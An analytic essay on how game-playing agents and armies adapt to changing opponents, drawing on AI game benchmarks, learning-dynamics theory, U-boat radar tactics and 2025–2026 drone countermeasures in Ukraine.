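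Recent models do learn from their opponents within a match, at least in simple games, but they have more trouble inferring what an opponent believes. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on a two-choice game of hide-and-seek. Its opponents were programs that form beliefs about the other player, and the researchers could read those beliefs directly. GPT-5.4 chose the best move in 67% of 54 test decisions when it used its own estimate of the opponent's belief, and in 96% when the researchers supplied the true belief. In a separate test, its estimates were less accurate than always guessing 50%.

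The same study has a clear example of adaptation that doesn't transfer. Xie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model that, playing as the seeker, won by 38 points over 50 rounds against an opponent that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones. It won by only 1 point against a program that models its opponent's learning, and lost by 9 to GPT-5.4.

These experiments mostly measure how well a model learns an opponent from scratch. They don't change the opponent mid-match, so they can't show how long a model would keep relying on a pattern that has stopped working.

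### Learning to exploit weak poker players

Poker programs that approximate an equilibrium usually ignore earlier hands. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) adds a memory to such a program. One part of the network summarises each earlier hand against the current opponent, and another combines these summaries into a description of how the opponent plays. The rest of the network processes only the current hand.

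AlphaExploitem trained against three kinds of opponent: a league of its strongest past versions, a wider collection of past versions, and hand-written players with obvious faults, such as raising almost every time. It learned sound play from the league, and training against the faulty players rewarded it for using its memory.

The researchers tested it on Leduc poker, a simplified six-card game, against the faulty players from training and 12 new ones. They then repeated the test with the same trained network but hid the earlier hands from it. The table shows profit in big blinds per hand.

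| Opponents | With earlier hands | Without earlier hands |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | +1.10 | +0.54 |
| New | +1.16 | +0.52 |

About half of the profit therefore came from remembering the opponent. A version trained only in the league, with no memory, also earned about 0.5, so the lower figures aren't just due to hiding information the network relied on. Against an equilibrium player, AlphaExploitem nearly broke even.

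The equal results against new opponents are less impressive than they look, because many of these opponents are variations on the styles in training, such as a slightly less aggressive raiser. In Kuhn poker, which is even smaller, profit fell from +0.38 against familiar opponents to +0.10 against new ones, though there was little to win from some of the new ones. One new Kuhn opponent switches every 50 hands between betting wildly and always giving up. It would have been a good test of how well the agent recovers after a switch, but Murgoci and colleagues report only average profit and acknowledge that they have no separate measure for changing opponents.

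### Revising a strategy between rounds

Some contests let players study their results and change their plans between rounds. In Yang, Lieret and colleagues' *CodeClash* (2025), language models write programs that compete in six games, including poker and Core War. After each round, the models receive the match records and can edit their code. Eight models played 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall but less than a third of the rounds that followed a loss. For o3, the figures were 65% and 26%. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models can't rethink a failing strategy. But a loss also suggests that the opponent is strong, so the next round is likely to be hard too. Suppose a model wins 95% of rounds in 70% of its tournaments and 15% of rounds in the rest, and never improves or gets worse. It wins 71% of rounds overall but only 25% of those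 after a loss. The low win rates after losses could therefore arise even if the models adapted as well as their opponents.

The models' editing habits are better evidence of poor adaptation. Apart from the two Claude Sonnet models, each model made changes unsupported by the match records or its own tests in more than 65% of rounds. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked its changes in most rounds. Access to the opponent's code didn't reliably help. In Core War, Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked at the code in 99% of rounds and its win rate fell slightly, while GPT-5 looked in 13% and its win rate rose by eight points. All eight models date from 2025, so these results are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

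The *MINDGAMES* (2026) competition included a Colonel Blotto game with three fields and several rounds, so players could adjust to how their opponents divided their units. Across the competition's four games, 76 teams entered 944 agents. One team found that its trained agents had overfitted to particular ways of dividing the units. Entries were frozen for the final stage, so an agent could adapt only through what it learned during a game. Illegal moves ended 8.5% of the Blotto games in that stage, and an agent can rise in the ranking just by making fewer of them.

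A frozen agent with no memory never adapts when the meta shifts, so its lag has no limit. *VGC-Bench* (2025) shows this in competitive Pokémon battles, where its best agent won games against a player who had qualified for the world championships, but strong players learned to beat it after enough games in a row. Trained exploiters won nearly every game. The professionals who played ROA-Star at StarCraft II also did better as they learned more about it.

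### When the game itself changes

The meta also shifts when developers release *balance patches*, which strengthen or weaken particular options. League of Legends patches are scheduled every two weeks, so a training run as long as AlphaStar's 44 days would span three of them. If each patch changed the best strategies, an agent that needed complete retraining would be out of date before the retraining finished.

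A patch can make an agent exploitable even if it played the old equilibrium perfectly. Suppose a patch raises C's win rate against A from 60% to 80%, which raises C's payoff against A from 0.2 to 0.6. An agent that still plays 3/7 A, 1/7 B and 3/7 C now loses 0.171 per game to C. If the patch instead lowers C's win rate to 40%, the circle disappears and the old mixture loses 0.171 per game to A. In both cases, the loss is the change in payoff (0.4) times the share of the old mixture given to the strategy that the patch weakened (3/7).

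There is little direct evidence of how much strength real agents lose after a patch. DeepMind avoided the question with AlphaStar by using only maps that were in both the old and the new set. To measure the loss, a tester would have to run the same frozen agent on both versions of a game against players who had had time to adjust. It would also help to know how much the patch changed the game. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025) develops measures of balance and strategic diversity and applies them to Age of Empires II and Hearthstone. Repeating such measurements before and after each patch would show which patches mattered.

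### A test that measures recovery

A test of adaptation needs opponents with known dates and a change partway through:

1. **Split the opponents by date.** Train the agent only on opponents from before a cutoff, and keep some of those back. For a language model, the cutoff should be no earlier than the end of its training data. The 43 rock-paper-scissors programs have been public for over 20 years, so a model may have read their code.
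2. **Test on three groups**: opponents from training, unfamiliar opponents from the same period, and later opponents. A drop between the first two groups shows overfitting. A further drop on the later group shows the cost of a changing meta.
3. **Change the pool during the test** without telling the agent. Run separate tests for a return to an old strategy, a new strategy and a change of rules, since an agent may handle one and fail at another.
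4. **Repeat each change many times** and average the score at each game after it. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, 400 repeats bring the standard error at each game down to 0.05 or less.
5. **Report recovery time**, such as the number of games until the agent reaches 90% of its eventual score against the new pool. The report should also give that eventual score, because an agent can recover quickly to a poor level.
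6. **Repeat the test with the agent's memory hidden.** Just after a change, the version without memory may do better, because the other one is still answering opponents who have gone.
7. **Train an exploiter against the agent while it is learning.** An opponent could show a false pattern, wait for the agent to respond and then punish the response.

Illegal moves should be counted separately throughout, as *MINDGAMES* does.

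Average score can't replace recovery time, because the average depends on how often the tester changes the pool. Suppose one agent takes 40 games to find the right answer in each phase of the rotating meta, then plays it every time. Another recognises each change at once, but plays the right answer only 60% of the time and the equilibrium mixture otherwise. The cautious agent averages 0.28 whatever the phase length. The slow agent also averages 0.28 with phases of 100 games, but 0.093 with phases of 50 and 0.42 with phases of 400. By trying several phase lengths, a tester can find the length below which an agent does worse than a version that never adapts. For the slow agent, that length is 40 games.

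## What can be predicted when two learners adapt to each other

The rotating meta changed on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the agent did. When both sides learn, each changes in response to the other, so a forecaster has to predict them together.

### An attacker and a defender

So far, both players have had the same options, but in many contests they have different roles. For example, an attacker might choose between attacks X and Y, and a defender between defences x and y. The table shows how often an attack succeeds.

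| | Defence x | Defence y |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack X** | 20% | 80% |
| **Attack Y** | 60% | 20% |

Suppose they start with X against x, where 20% of attacks succeed. If each side in turn plays its best response:

1. The attacker switches to Y, and success rises to 60%.
2. The defender switches to y, and success falls to 20%.
3. The attacker goes back to X, and success rises to 80%.
4. The defender goes back to x, and success falls to 20%, where it started.

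This can go on forever, because in every cell of the table one side would gain by switching. To find the equilibrium, let the attacker use X with probability p. Attacks then succeed with probability 0.6 − 0.4p against x and 0.2 + 0.6p against y. The two probabilities are equal when p = 0.4. The same calculation for the defender gives x a probability of 0.6. Either side can hold the success rate at 44% by playing its equilibrium mixture, whatever the other does.

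As with the three agents, the table shows which switch comes next but not when, because the timing depends on how long each side takes to adapt. If each side takes 30 days, a full round takes 120 days and 45% of attacks succeed on average. If the attacker takes only 10 days and the defender still takes 30, a round takes 80 days and the average rises to 57.5%.

The average isn't always close to 44%, but regret limits how far away it can be. Whatever mix of defences the defender used over a period, at least one of the two attacks, if used throughout, would have succeeded at least 44% of the time. The attacker's average is therefore at least 44% minus its own average regret. By the same argument, it is at most 44% plus the defender's average regret. In the 10-day case the defender has a lot of regret, since using x throughout would have held the same attacks to a 40% success rate.

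### Circling the equilibrium

Best responses are all or nothing, whereas most learning rules shift play gradually. In one large family, called *follow the regularised leader*, a player keeps a running total of what each option would have earned so far and favours the options with the highest totals. The best-known member is *multiplicative weights*, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to

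exp(step size × running total)

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that two players using regularized learning in a zero-sum game cycle around the equilibrium without reaching it. Almost every path repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its starting point. The proof assumes that both players adjust continuously and that the equilibrium uses every strategy. If the equilibrium leaves some strategies out, the players gradually stop using them and keep cycling among the rest. Play can settle only if the game has exactly one equilibrium and each player uses a single strategy in it.

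The time averages approach the equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that a learner's average regret after time t is at most a constant divided by t, whatever the opponent does. For multiplicative weights with two options and a step size of 1, the constant is ln 2, or about 0.69. By t = 100, the average success rate in the attack-defence game is therefore between 43.3% and 44.7%, even if the attacker is still swinging between playing mostly X and mostly Y.

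### Spiralling outward

Real learners adjust in steps. If both sides update at the same time, each responds to the other's previous strategy, and the loop their strategies trace around the equilibrium widens. Near the equilibrium of the attack-defence game, two multiplicative-weights learners with a step size of 0.1 take about 262 rounds to complete a loop, and each loop is about 8% wider than the one before.

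*Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) analyzes gradient descent, another rule from the same family, in games with two options per side. After a limited number of rounds, at least one player always uses a single option rather than a mixture. The loops also get longer, so completing twice as many takes about four times as many rounds. The players' average strategies still converge to the exact equilibrium, and average regret shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) likewise finds that actual play concentrates on single strategies, even though the equilibrium of a game like rock-paper-scissors is a mixture.

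This makes it easy to see which strategy a learner is using now but hard to predict when it will switch. Suppose the attacker uses a step size of 1 and the defender has just moved to y, against which X earns 0.6 points more than Y every round. If Y's running total is 3 points ahead, the attacker is using Y 95% of the time and X will catch up in 5 rounds. If Y is 6 points ahead, the attacker is using Y 99.8% of the time and X needs 10 rounds. An observer who saw only a few attacks could barely tell these cases apart, even though the switch takes twice as long in the second.

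### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

If the learners' play follows a regular loop, a forecaster can extrapolate it. In a *chaotic* system, a small error in estimating the starting point grows exponentially, so two almost identical starts lead to quite different play.

*Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) found that learning can become chaotic in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a tie pays one player a small amount at the other's expense. Both players learned by reinforcement, adjusted continuously and never forgot a result. In the ordinary game, where ties pay nothing, play was regular. When a tie was worth 0.25 (a win is worth 1), three of the five tabulated starting points led to chaos. When it was worth 0.5, four did. Regular and chaotic paths lay so close together that nobody could say in advance which kind a given starting point would produce.

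Their measured growth rates give a rough limit on how far ahead a forecast can reach:

forecast horizon = ln(largest acceptable error / initial error) / growth rate

The highest listed rate of error growth is 0.0616 per unit of time. In one unit, a strategy that earns one point more than average multiplies its share by about 2.7. At that rate of error growth, an initial error of 0.1 percentage points would reach 10 percentage points in about 75 units. Each tenfold improvement in the precision of the initial measurement would delay this by only about 37 units.

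*Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) proved that multiplicative weights with fixed steps is chaotic in zero-sum games, including matching pennies, which has the same kind of loop as the attack-defence game. The time a small error takes to double is at most of the order of 1 / (step size)², so learners that take smaller steps may stay predictable for longer. However, the result is about the running totals, and very different totals can produce nearly the same play. In the example with leads of 3 and 6 points, the uncertainty mainly affects the timing.

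Sato and colleagues found an extreme case of this when ties gave the two players payoffs of 0.1 and −0.05, so that the game was no longer zero-sum. The players kept moving from rock to paper to scissors, but the time they spent near each one varied irregularly, so an observer could have predicted the next strategy but not when the players would move to it.

Predictability also depends on whether the players update together or take turns. Feng, Piliouras and Wang (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy of Learning in Games*, consider an observer who knows the learning rule but is slightly unsure of the starting point. They solve a simplified case in which strategies can be any numbers instead of probabilities. In this case, the observer's uncertainty about current play grows exponentially if the players update together but stays bounded if they take turns. They also simulate rock-paper-scissors with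 players who take turns, using 400 starting points in a tiny square. The variance still grew 400-fold later in the simulation, and by then the average of the 400 paths was a poor guide to any one of them.

### What is left to forecast

Cheung and Piliouras compare predicting learning in games to forecasting the weather, where nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular day next year, but the usual rainfall for the month is known. Learning in games has similar regularities. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) fitted equations to a small amount of data from the chaotic rock-paper-scissors game with ties worth 0.25. The fitted system visited almost the same parts of the strategy space as the real one.

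People's play is also partly predictable at this level. *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* found that laboratory groups kept cycling, which is evidence that the direction of change can be forecast. In *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, groups of 12 people played 100 rounds under different payoffs. The equilibrium under all of the payoffs was to play each move one third of the time, but groups strayed far from it more often when a win paid only slightly more than a tie. Unlike the equilibrium, a model of gradual learning predicts this difference.

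Averages can be predicted most reliably when the game is zero-sum and its payoffs are fixed. In Sato and colleagues' zero-sum game, players earned the equilibrium payoff on average even when their play was chaotic. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) lets the payoffs change on a repeating schedule while the equilibrium stays the same. The players' average strategies can then fail to approach the equilibrium, though their average payoffs still approach the average value of the games in the schedule. Outside zero-sum games, even average payoffs may differ from the equilibrium payoff. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes chaotic learning among players with largely shared interests, who earn less on average than they would at equilibrium.

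### More moves and more players

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated random two-player games with 50 moves per player, played by learners that gradually forgot old results. Play settled when the game was close to zero-sum and memories were short. With longer memories and less strictly opposed interests, it often cycled or became chaotic. In the most extreme runs, a move could be popular for a while, drop to a probability as low as 10⁻⁷², and then return. An observer who saw the drop would reasonably but wrongly have concluded that the learner had abandoned the move for good.

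How much past data helps a forecaster depends on the *dimension* of the chaos, roughly the number of independent ways in which play varies. If the dimension is low, the forecaster can look for earlier moments that resemble the present and see what happened next. Sato and colleagues estimate that above about five dimensions this method needs an enormous amount of data. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds that chaos can occur with only two moves per player, but that it is low-dimensional. A contest like the attack-defence game should therefore be easier to forecast than one with fifty moves per player, even if both are chaotic.

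Adding players can make play less likely to settle. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, calculated how much players must forget for play to settle, relative to how sharply they favour the better moves. When the players' payoffs are unrelated and each has very many moves, this ratio has to exceed √(e × (number of players − 1)), which is 1.65 for two players and 3.30 for five. Any forgetting is enough in two-player zero-sum games, but not with three or more players, even if their payoffs add up to zero. Griffin, Semonsen and Belmonte (2020), in *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks*, found chaos even in ordinary rock-paper-scissors when three learners played each other in a ring.

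### A quick test for whether play will settle

Simulating every learning rule on every game would take a long time. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, offer a short cut that needs only the payoffs. It uses the best responses to find all the loops, and all the stable pairs, in which each strategy is a best response to the other. Then

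cycle share = (moves per player in loops) / (moves per player in loops + number of stable pairs)

The attack-defence game has one loop, with two moves per player, and no stable pair, so its share is 2 / (2 + 0) = 1. A larger game with one such loop and one stable pair would have a share of 2 / (2 + 1) = 2/3.

A test of the cycle share ran six learning rules on 1,000 random games with 20 moves per player, from 100 starting points in each game. After games with the same loops and stable pairs were grouped together, the cycle share explained more than 75% of the variation in how often each rule failed to settle. It works less well for a single game. Fictitious play, for instance, often settled on a mixture of moves despite the loops.

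Most large competitive games have loops when their payoffs are drawn at random. With ten moves per player and a correlation of −0.7 between the two players' payoffs, only 2.7% of random games had none. Real games aren't random, and Pangallo and colleagues leave open whether real games have fewer loops. They also found that learners who failed to settle didn't follow the loops closely. A forecaster can therefore treat the cycle share as a warning that play will keep changing, but can't use it to predict the order of the changes in a big game.

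### Learners that settle down

Fictitious play brings a player's average strategy to the equilibrium, and regularised training brings the current strategy close to it. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* (2026) builds on a method in which the player runs an ordinary learning rule but plays something close to the average of all the strategies the rule has produced so far. Because that average approaches the equilibrium, the player's actual behaviour does too.

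Another remedy is an *optimistic* update, which counts the latest result twice and subtracts the one before it. This assumes that the opponent will keep moving in the same direction. For two learners near the equilibrium of the attack-defence game, again with a step size of 0.1, it makes each loop about 7% narrower instead of 8% wider. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) describes convergence in zero-sum games as well established for optimistic gradient descent, although researchers still don't know the best achievable speed.

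Convergence can be very slow when players see only the payoffs of their own moves. In *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics*, the distance from equilibrium shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so getting ten times closer takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) shows that a square-root rate is possible if players can also see their opponent's moves, so the same improvement takes about 100 times as many rounds.

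Forgetting and random errors have less reliable effects. In *Coupled Replicator Equations*, learners with fading memories could still end up in loops or chaos. In *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023) found that mistakes sometimes create chaos and sometimes suppress it and lead the players to the equilibrium.

Convergence results are risky to rely on in a real contest, because neither side controls how the other learns. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that many convergence proofs assume all agents learn in much the same way, which they consider unrealistic. They also note that most evidence of chaos comes from small, abstract games, and they knew of no case among the frontier AI systems of the time.

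Regular behaviour may also stop once someone notices it. Sato and colleagues argue that an opponent who can extrapolate a player's regular learning will profit from it. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners end up either at the equilibrium or in chaos, since neither leaves a pattern to exploit. An accurate forecast could therefore become wrong if the players read it.

### When the table grows

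All these models assume a fixed list of strategies. In the attack-defence game, suppose the attacker invents Z, which succeeds 80% of the time against x and 40% against y. Z is better than Y against both defences, so the attacker stops using Y. The equilibrium success rate becomes 56%, and the defender should now use x only 40% of the time. If the defender then invents a defence that limits every attack to a 30% success rate, the equilibrium rate falls to 30% and the loop disappears.

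A forecaster who had studied a hundred rounds of the old loop would have mispredicted the average both times. Hammond and colleagues describe a related danger, in which new agents arrive and abruptly change how a whole system behaves.

### What a forecast can contain

| Question | Can it be forecast? | In the attack-defence game | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next counter | Yes, in small games | After Y against x, the defender moves to y | The forecaster knows the table and the current strategies, and players respond to each other's latest move |
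| Direction of change | Often | X, then Y, then X again for the attacker | The game has a clear loop and players don't settle |
| Range | Yes | Between 20% and 80% of attacks succeed | Nobody adds a strategy |
| Long-run average | Yes, within limits | 44%, give or take each side's regret | The game is zero-sum and its table is fixed |
| Exact sequence of play | Only a short way ahead if learning is chaotic | The precise mixture in a distant round | Better measurement adds little time |
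| Date of a switch | Not from the table alone | When the attacker returns to X | Requires the lags or the hidden running totals |
| New options | No | Z, or the defence that stops it | Needs information from outside the table |

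## How weapons and countermeasures have adapted in war

A payoff table doesn't show how long players take to adapt, and it leaves out weapons that nobody has invented yet. The history of war gives some evidence about both. People did nearly all of the adapting in these cases, and none of it came from AI systems trained against each other.

### Radar and U-boats in the Bay of Biscay

From 1940, German submarines, or U-boats, based at ports on the French Atlantic coast had to cross the Bay of Biscay to reach the convoys they hunted. *The Radar Battle of the Bay of Biscay* (Lovell, 1945) called the bay a "transit area". The crossing took days, and a U-boat had to surface regularly to recharge its batteries. It could surface by day, when lookouts could see an aircraft coming, or at night.

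| Date | Change | What U-boats did next |
|---|---|---|
| June 1942 | British aircraft combine radar with a searchlight and attack at night | Surfaced by day |
| Late summer 1942 | Germans fit Metox, a receiver that warns of the radar | Went back to surfacing at night |
| March 1943 | British aircraft start using a 10-centimetre radar that Metox can't detect | Surfaced by day again, in groups, and shot back |
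| August 1943 | German command gives up daytime crossings | Went back to surfacing at night |
| September 1943 | Germans introduce Naxos, a receiver for the new radar | Kept surfacing at night |
| 1944 | Snorkels let U-boats recharge under water | Seldom surfaced fully |

Germany lost many U-boats when they crossed by day in 1943. Over three months in the middle of that year, the Allies sank 27 U-boats in the area, 24 of them from the air. In July, over a quarter of the air attacks sank a U-boat. The boats then went back to surfacing at night, and on 8 September the German command noted that more aircraft were flying but had hardly spotted or attacked a boat.

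The command credited a new receiver called Wanze, but Wanze couldn't detect the 10-centimetre radar either, so the change of tactics is a likelier explanation. The Germans had also suspected that radiation from Metox was leading aircraft to the boats, a fear that the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of the Atlantic Volume 3 Technical Intelligence from Allied Communications Intelligence* calls "the radiation specter". Mistakes like these lengthen the adaptation lag, because engineers have to work out what a receiver should detect before they can build the right one.

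U-boats twice switched from surfacing at night to surfacing by day, and later switched back each time. These tactics formed a cycle, much like the attack-defence game, because each choice worked best while the aircraft were better prepared for the other. The equipment, by contrast, mostly moved in one direction, towards shorter radar wavelengths. The snorkel then removed most of the need to surface. From 11 June 1944 to the end of the month, aircraft sank only one U-boat in the Biscay and Channel area.

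### Small drones at the front in Ukraine

Operators in Ukraine first steered small attack drones by radio while watching a video feed, and both armies learned to jam the signals. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, puts the success rate of manually steered drones at about 10% to 20%. It attributes this low rate to jamming and a shortage of skilled operators.

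Some responses to jamming come quickly. Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the research organisation CNA, estimated in summer 2025 that new drones and new defences appeared every two weeks to three months, as David Axe reports for CEPA, a policy institute in Washington. David Kirichenko, a war correspondent, told Axe that a few months was typical but that some changes took only weeks, such as Russian operators experimenting with different radio frequencies.

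From 2024, first Russian and then Ukrainian units flew drones controlled through a thin optical fibre that unreels behind them. Jammers have no effect on this link, so defenders have used physical countermeasures, such as nets over supply roads. The fibre limits how far and how freely the drone can fly.

Units can also get around jamming by letting software fly the last part of the route. According to CSIS, this raises the success rate to about 70–80%, and units need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The two claims are consistent, since a 12% success rate means about eight drones per hit and a 75% rate means 1.3. But the figures come from people who use or sell these systems, and CSIS doesn't describe a trial in which both kinds of drone attacked similar targets. CSIS also counts a hit within a "reasonable radius" as good enough in some cases.

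Autonomous guidance had little effect on the war as a whole at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones in total. If each of the 10,000 succeeded 75% of the time instead of 15%, the average success rate across all drones would have risen by only 0.3 percentage points. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy drone hardware in weeks, but that encryption makes the software much harder to copy. CSIS gives no date for an effective Russian countermeasure to autonomous guidance.

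Russian forces also found a way to bring back attacks with armoured vehicles. Drones had made these vehicles so vulnerable that Russian troops mostly attacked on foot. In October 2025, they began sending vehicles forward under thick fog, which blinded the ordinary cameras on most Ukrainian drones. They broke through Ukrainian lines around the city of Pokrovsk in early November. Ukraine then fitted many drones with thermal cameras, which can see through fog. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to four by the end of the year. Axe credits the cameras for this decline, but the weather and heavy Russian losses may have contributed.

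### From propeller drones to jet drones

Counts are better for the drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, although nearly all of these counts come from Ukrainian officials. Russia started using the Shahed, a cheap propeller-driven drone of Iranian design, in 2022. By the winter of 2026, Ukraine was shooting down 95% to 98% of Shaheds, according to Meduza's *Why Russia's jet-powered 'Geran' drones are so hard to shoot down* (2026).

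Interceptor drones, which chase and destroy other drones, became a large part of this defence. Ukraine had already used them in combat in 2025. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptor flights rose by nearly 55% from February to March 2026, and that interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May. Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week that month, and its launches then dropped. Harasym and colleagues take this as a sign that Ukraine had gained the advantage. The drop doesn't show how much the interceptors achieved, because Russia may also have been preparing its next weapon.

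That weapon was a jet-powered version of the Shahed. Russia launched 300 to 350 of them in June and about 1,500 in July. They fly at around 400 km/h according to the Ukrainian defence ministry, and up to 500 km/h according to NTB's *Russiske jetdrevne droner skaper store problemer for Ukraina*. ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026) reported on 1 October that Ukraine's fastest interceptors typically reached only 300 to 400 km/h.

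The share of all Russian drones that Ukraine shot down fell to 88% on 27 August and 79% on 31 August. Russia's use of jet-powered drones could explain the fall even if Ukraine's defences against older drones had not got worse. Over four days at the end of the month, about 800 of roughly 1,500 Russian drones were jet-powered. If Ukraine shot down 60% of those and 96% of the others, its overall rate would have been 77%.

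### The recovery against jet drones

Ukraine's success rate against jet drones hit a low in September and then rose. The August figures come from the Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat, quoted in *Ігнат* (Первак). *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) gives President Zelensky's figures for September and commander-in-chief Mykhailo Drapatyi's for December. The October and November rates come from the General Staff, as reported in *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones* (Murdoch, 2026) and *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026).

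| Period in 2026 | Jet drones launched | Share stopped | Number not stopped per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | over 2,800 | about 60% | about 36 |
| September | 2,730 | about 55% | about 41 |
| Late October | – | nearly 60% | – |
| One week in late November | about 1,100 | 77% | about 36 |
| Early December | – | at least 80% | – |

The last column matters most to people on the ground, and it hardly changed. Vivdych counts 255 jet drones that Ukraine failed to shoot down in the November week, or 36 a day, the same as in August. The defence had improved a lot, but Russia was launching about 75% more jet drones a day than in August or September. If launches had stayed at the September level, about 21 a day would have got past the defences. One week may not be typical, though, and some of the drones that Ukraine didn't shoot down may have missed their targets.

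The September figures are also in doubt. By Zelensky's numbers, Ukraine stopped about 1,500 jet drones that month, but the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026) lists 1,935. If Russia launched 2,730, the ministry's count would put the success rate at 71% and the recovery since September at nine percentage points instead of 25. The two totals may be based on different definitions, or one may be wrong. Ukraine has offered its units five times the usual reward points for downing a jet drone, which gives them a reason to claim doubtful cases.

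Results from single raids are even less reliable guides. NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) reports a daytime raid on 30 September in which Ukraine stopped 146 jet drones. The 84% rate did not become normal until two months later.

New interceptors explain only part of the improvement. Drapatyi said that American-made F-16 fighters shoot down 40% of all jet drones. If he meant 40% of those launched, F-16s account for half of the drones stopped. He also said that Ukraine had trouble getting enough missiles for the jets, so the success rate could fall again even if Russia changes nothing. Limits on US satellite services also exposed Ukraine's reliance on American technology, as Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026) reports.

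Forecasts of the recovery varied. At the start of September, Ukrainian defence-industry sources expected a way to counter the jet drones within a month. A month later, manufacturers told the Associated Press that building enough new interceptors and training their pilots could take up to six months. The first forecast was too optimistic, at least for nationwide results.

### How long an answer takes

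| Change | Answer | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Night attacks with radar and searchlight, June 1942 | Metox, late summer 1942 | 2 to 3 months |
| 10-centimetre radar, March 1943 | Naxos, September 1943 | about 6 months |
| Armoured attacks in fog, October 2025 | Thermal cameras, by December 2025 | about 2 months |
| Interceptor drones in large numbers, March 2026 | Jet drones in large numbers, July 2026 | about 4 months |
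| Jet drones in large numbers, July 2026 | At least 80% of them stopped, December 2026 | about 5 months |

These lags depend on which event they are measured from. UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*, from a Ukrainian government-linked outlet, reports that Russia took about two and a half years to go from experimental jet drones to producing 3,000 a month. Russia must therefore have started work on them long before Ukraine was flying interceptors in large numbers. Russia developed the jets in parallel with the interceptors and had them ready when they became useful, although they look like a response that took four months.

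Ukraine could have started earlier as well. It recovered an intact Geran-3 jet drone in September 2025, and reaching 80% took nearly 15 months from then. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the threat. Ukraine could tell from the intact drone that Russia had the technology, but not how many drones it would build.

The estimate of two weeks to three months is therefore reasonable for modifications such as a new frequency or camera, but too short for a new class of weapon. It also covers only the time until a response first appears, and the response may need many more months to have much effect. A Ukrainian official said around the start of September that the country had drones able to shoot down the newest jets, but only a few hundred when it needed thousands. The lag calculation for a rotating meta omits this second delay because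 a game-playing agent can use a new strategy in every match as soon as it learns it.

### Speed or mass

Axe's main concern is speed. He compares the pace in Ukraine with a US development cycle of three or four years, which he calls 12 times slower. He gets that ratio by using three months, the slow end of Bendett's range. At the fast end, the American cycle would be at least 78 times slower. But his American example is a heavy bomber drone, and developing one is a much bigger job than changing a frequency. Russia's two and a half years for mass-produced jet drones is not much shorter than the American cycle. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, also stresses speed and describes the war as a contest over reaction time, but there it also means the few moments a crew has to respond to an incoming drone.

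Maksym Zhorin, deputy commander of Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, puts more weight on production. He said that Ukraine had completely lost the initiative with jet drones, and pointed to Russia's mass production of them. Harasym and colleagues want Ukraine to anticipate the next threat and then quickly produce a countermeasure in large numbers.

The jet-drone figures mostly support the case for mass. Ukraine adapted within months, but Russia offset much of the benefit by launching more drones. In November, УНН's *Украина перехватывает до 99% российских ударных дронов, но враг готовит новую угрозу* (2026) described 3,000 jet drones a month as Russia's plan, not its current level. But launches in late November ran at over 4,700 a month, so Russia was either drawing on stocks or producing more than 3,000 a month.

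Speed still matters when a small change can disable a weapon that an army already has in large numbers. With the thermal cameras, for example, Ukraine only had to change the camera on many of the drones it was already making.

### Rock-paper-scissors or arms race

A war resembles rock-paper-scissors only if old methods become useful again because the enemy has adapted to the new ones. In an arms race, each side's weapons get faster, cheaper or more numerous, and the old ones stay obsolete. Surfacing at night in the Bay of Biscay did become useful again in this way. The cases from Ukraine are weaker evidence of such a cycle.

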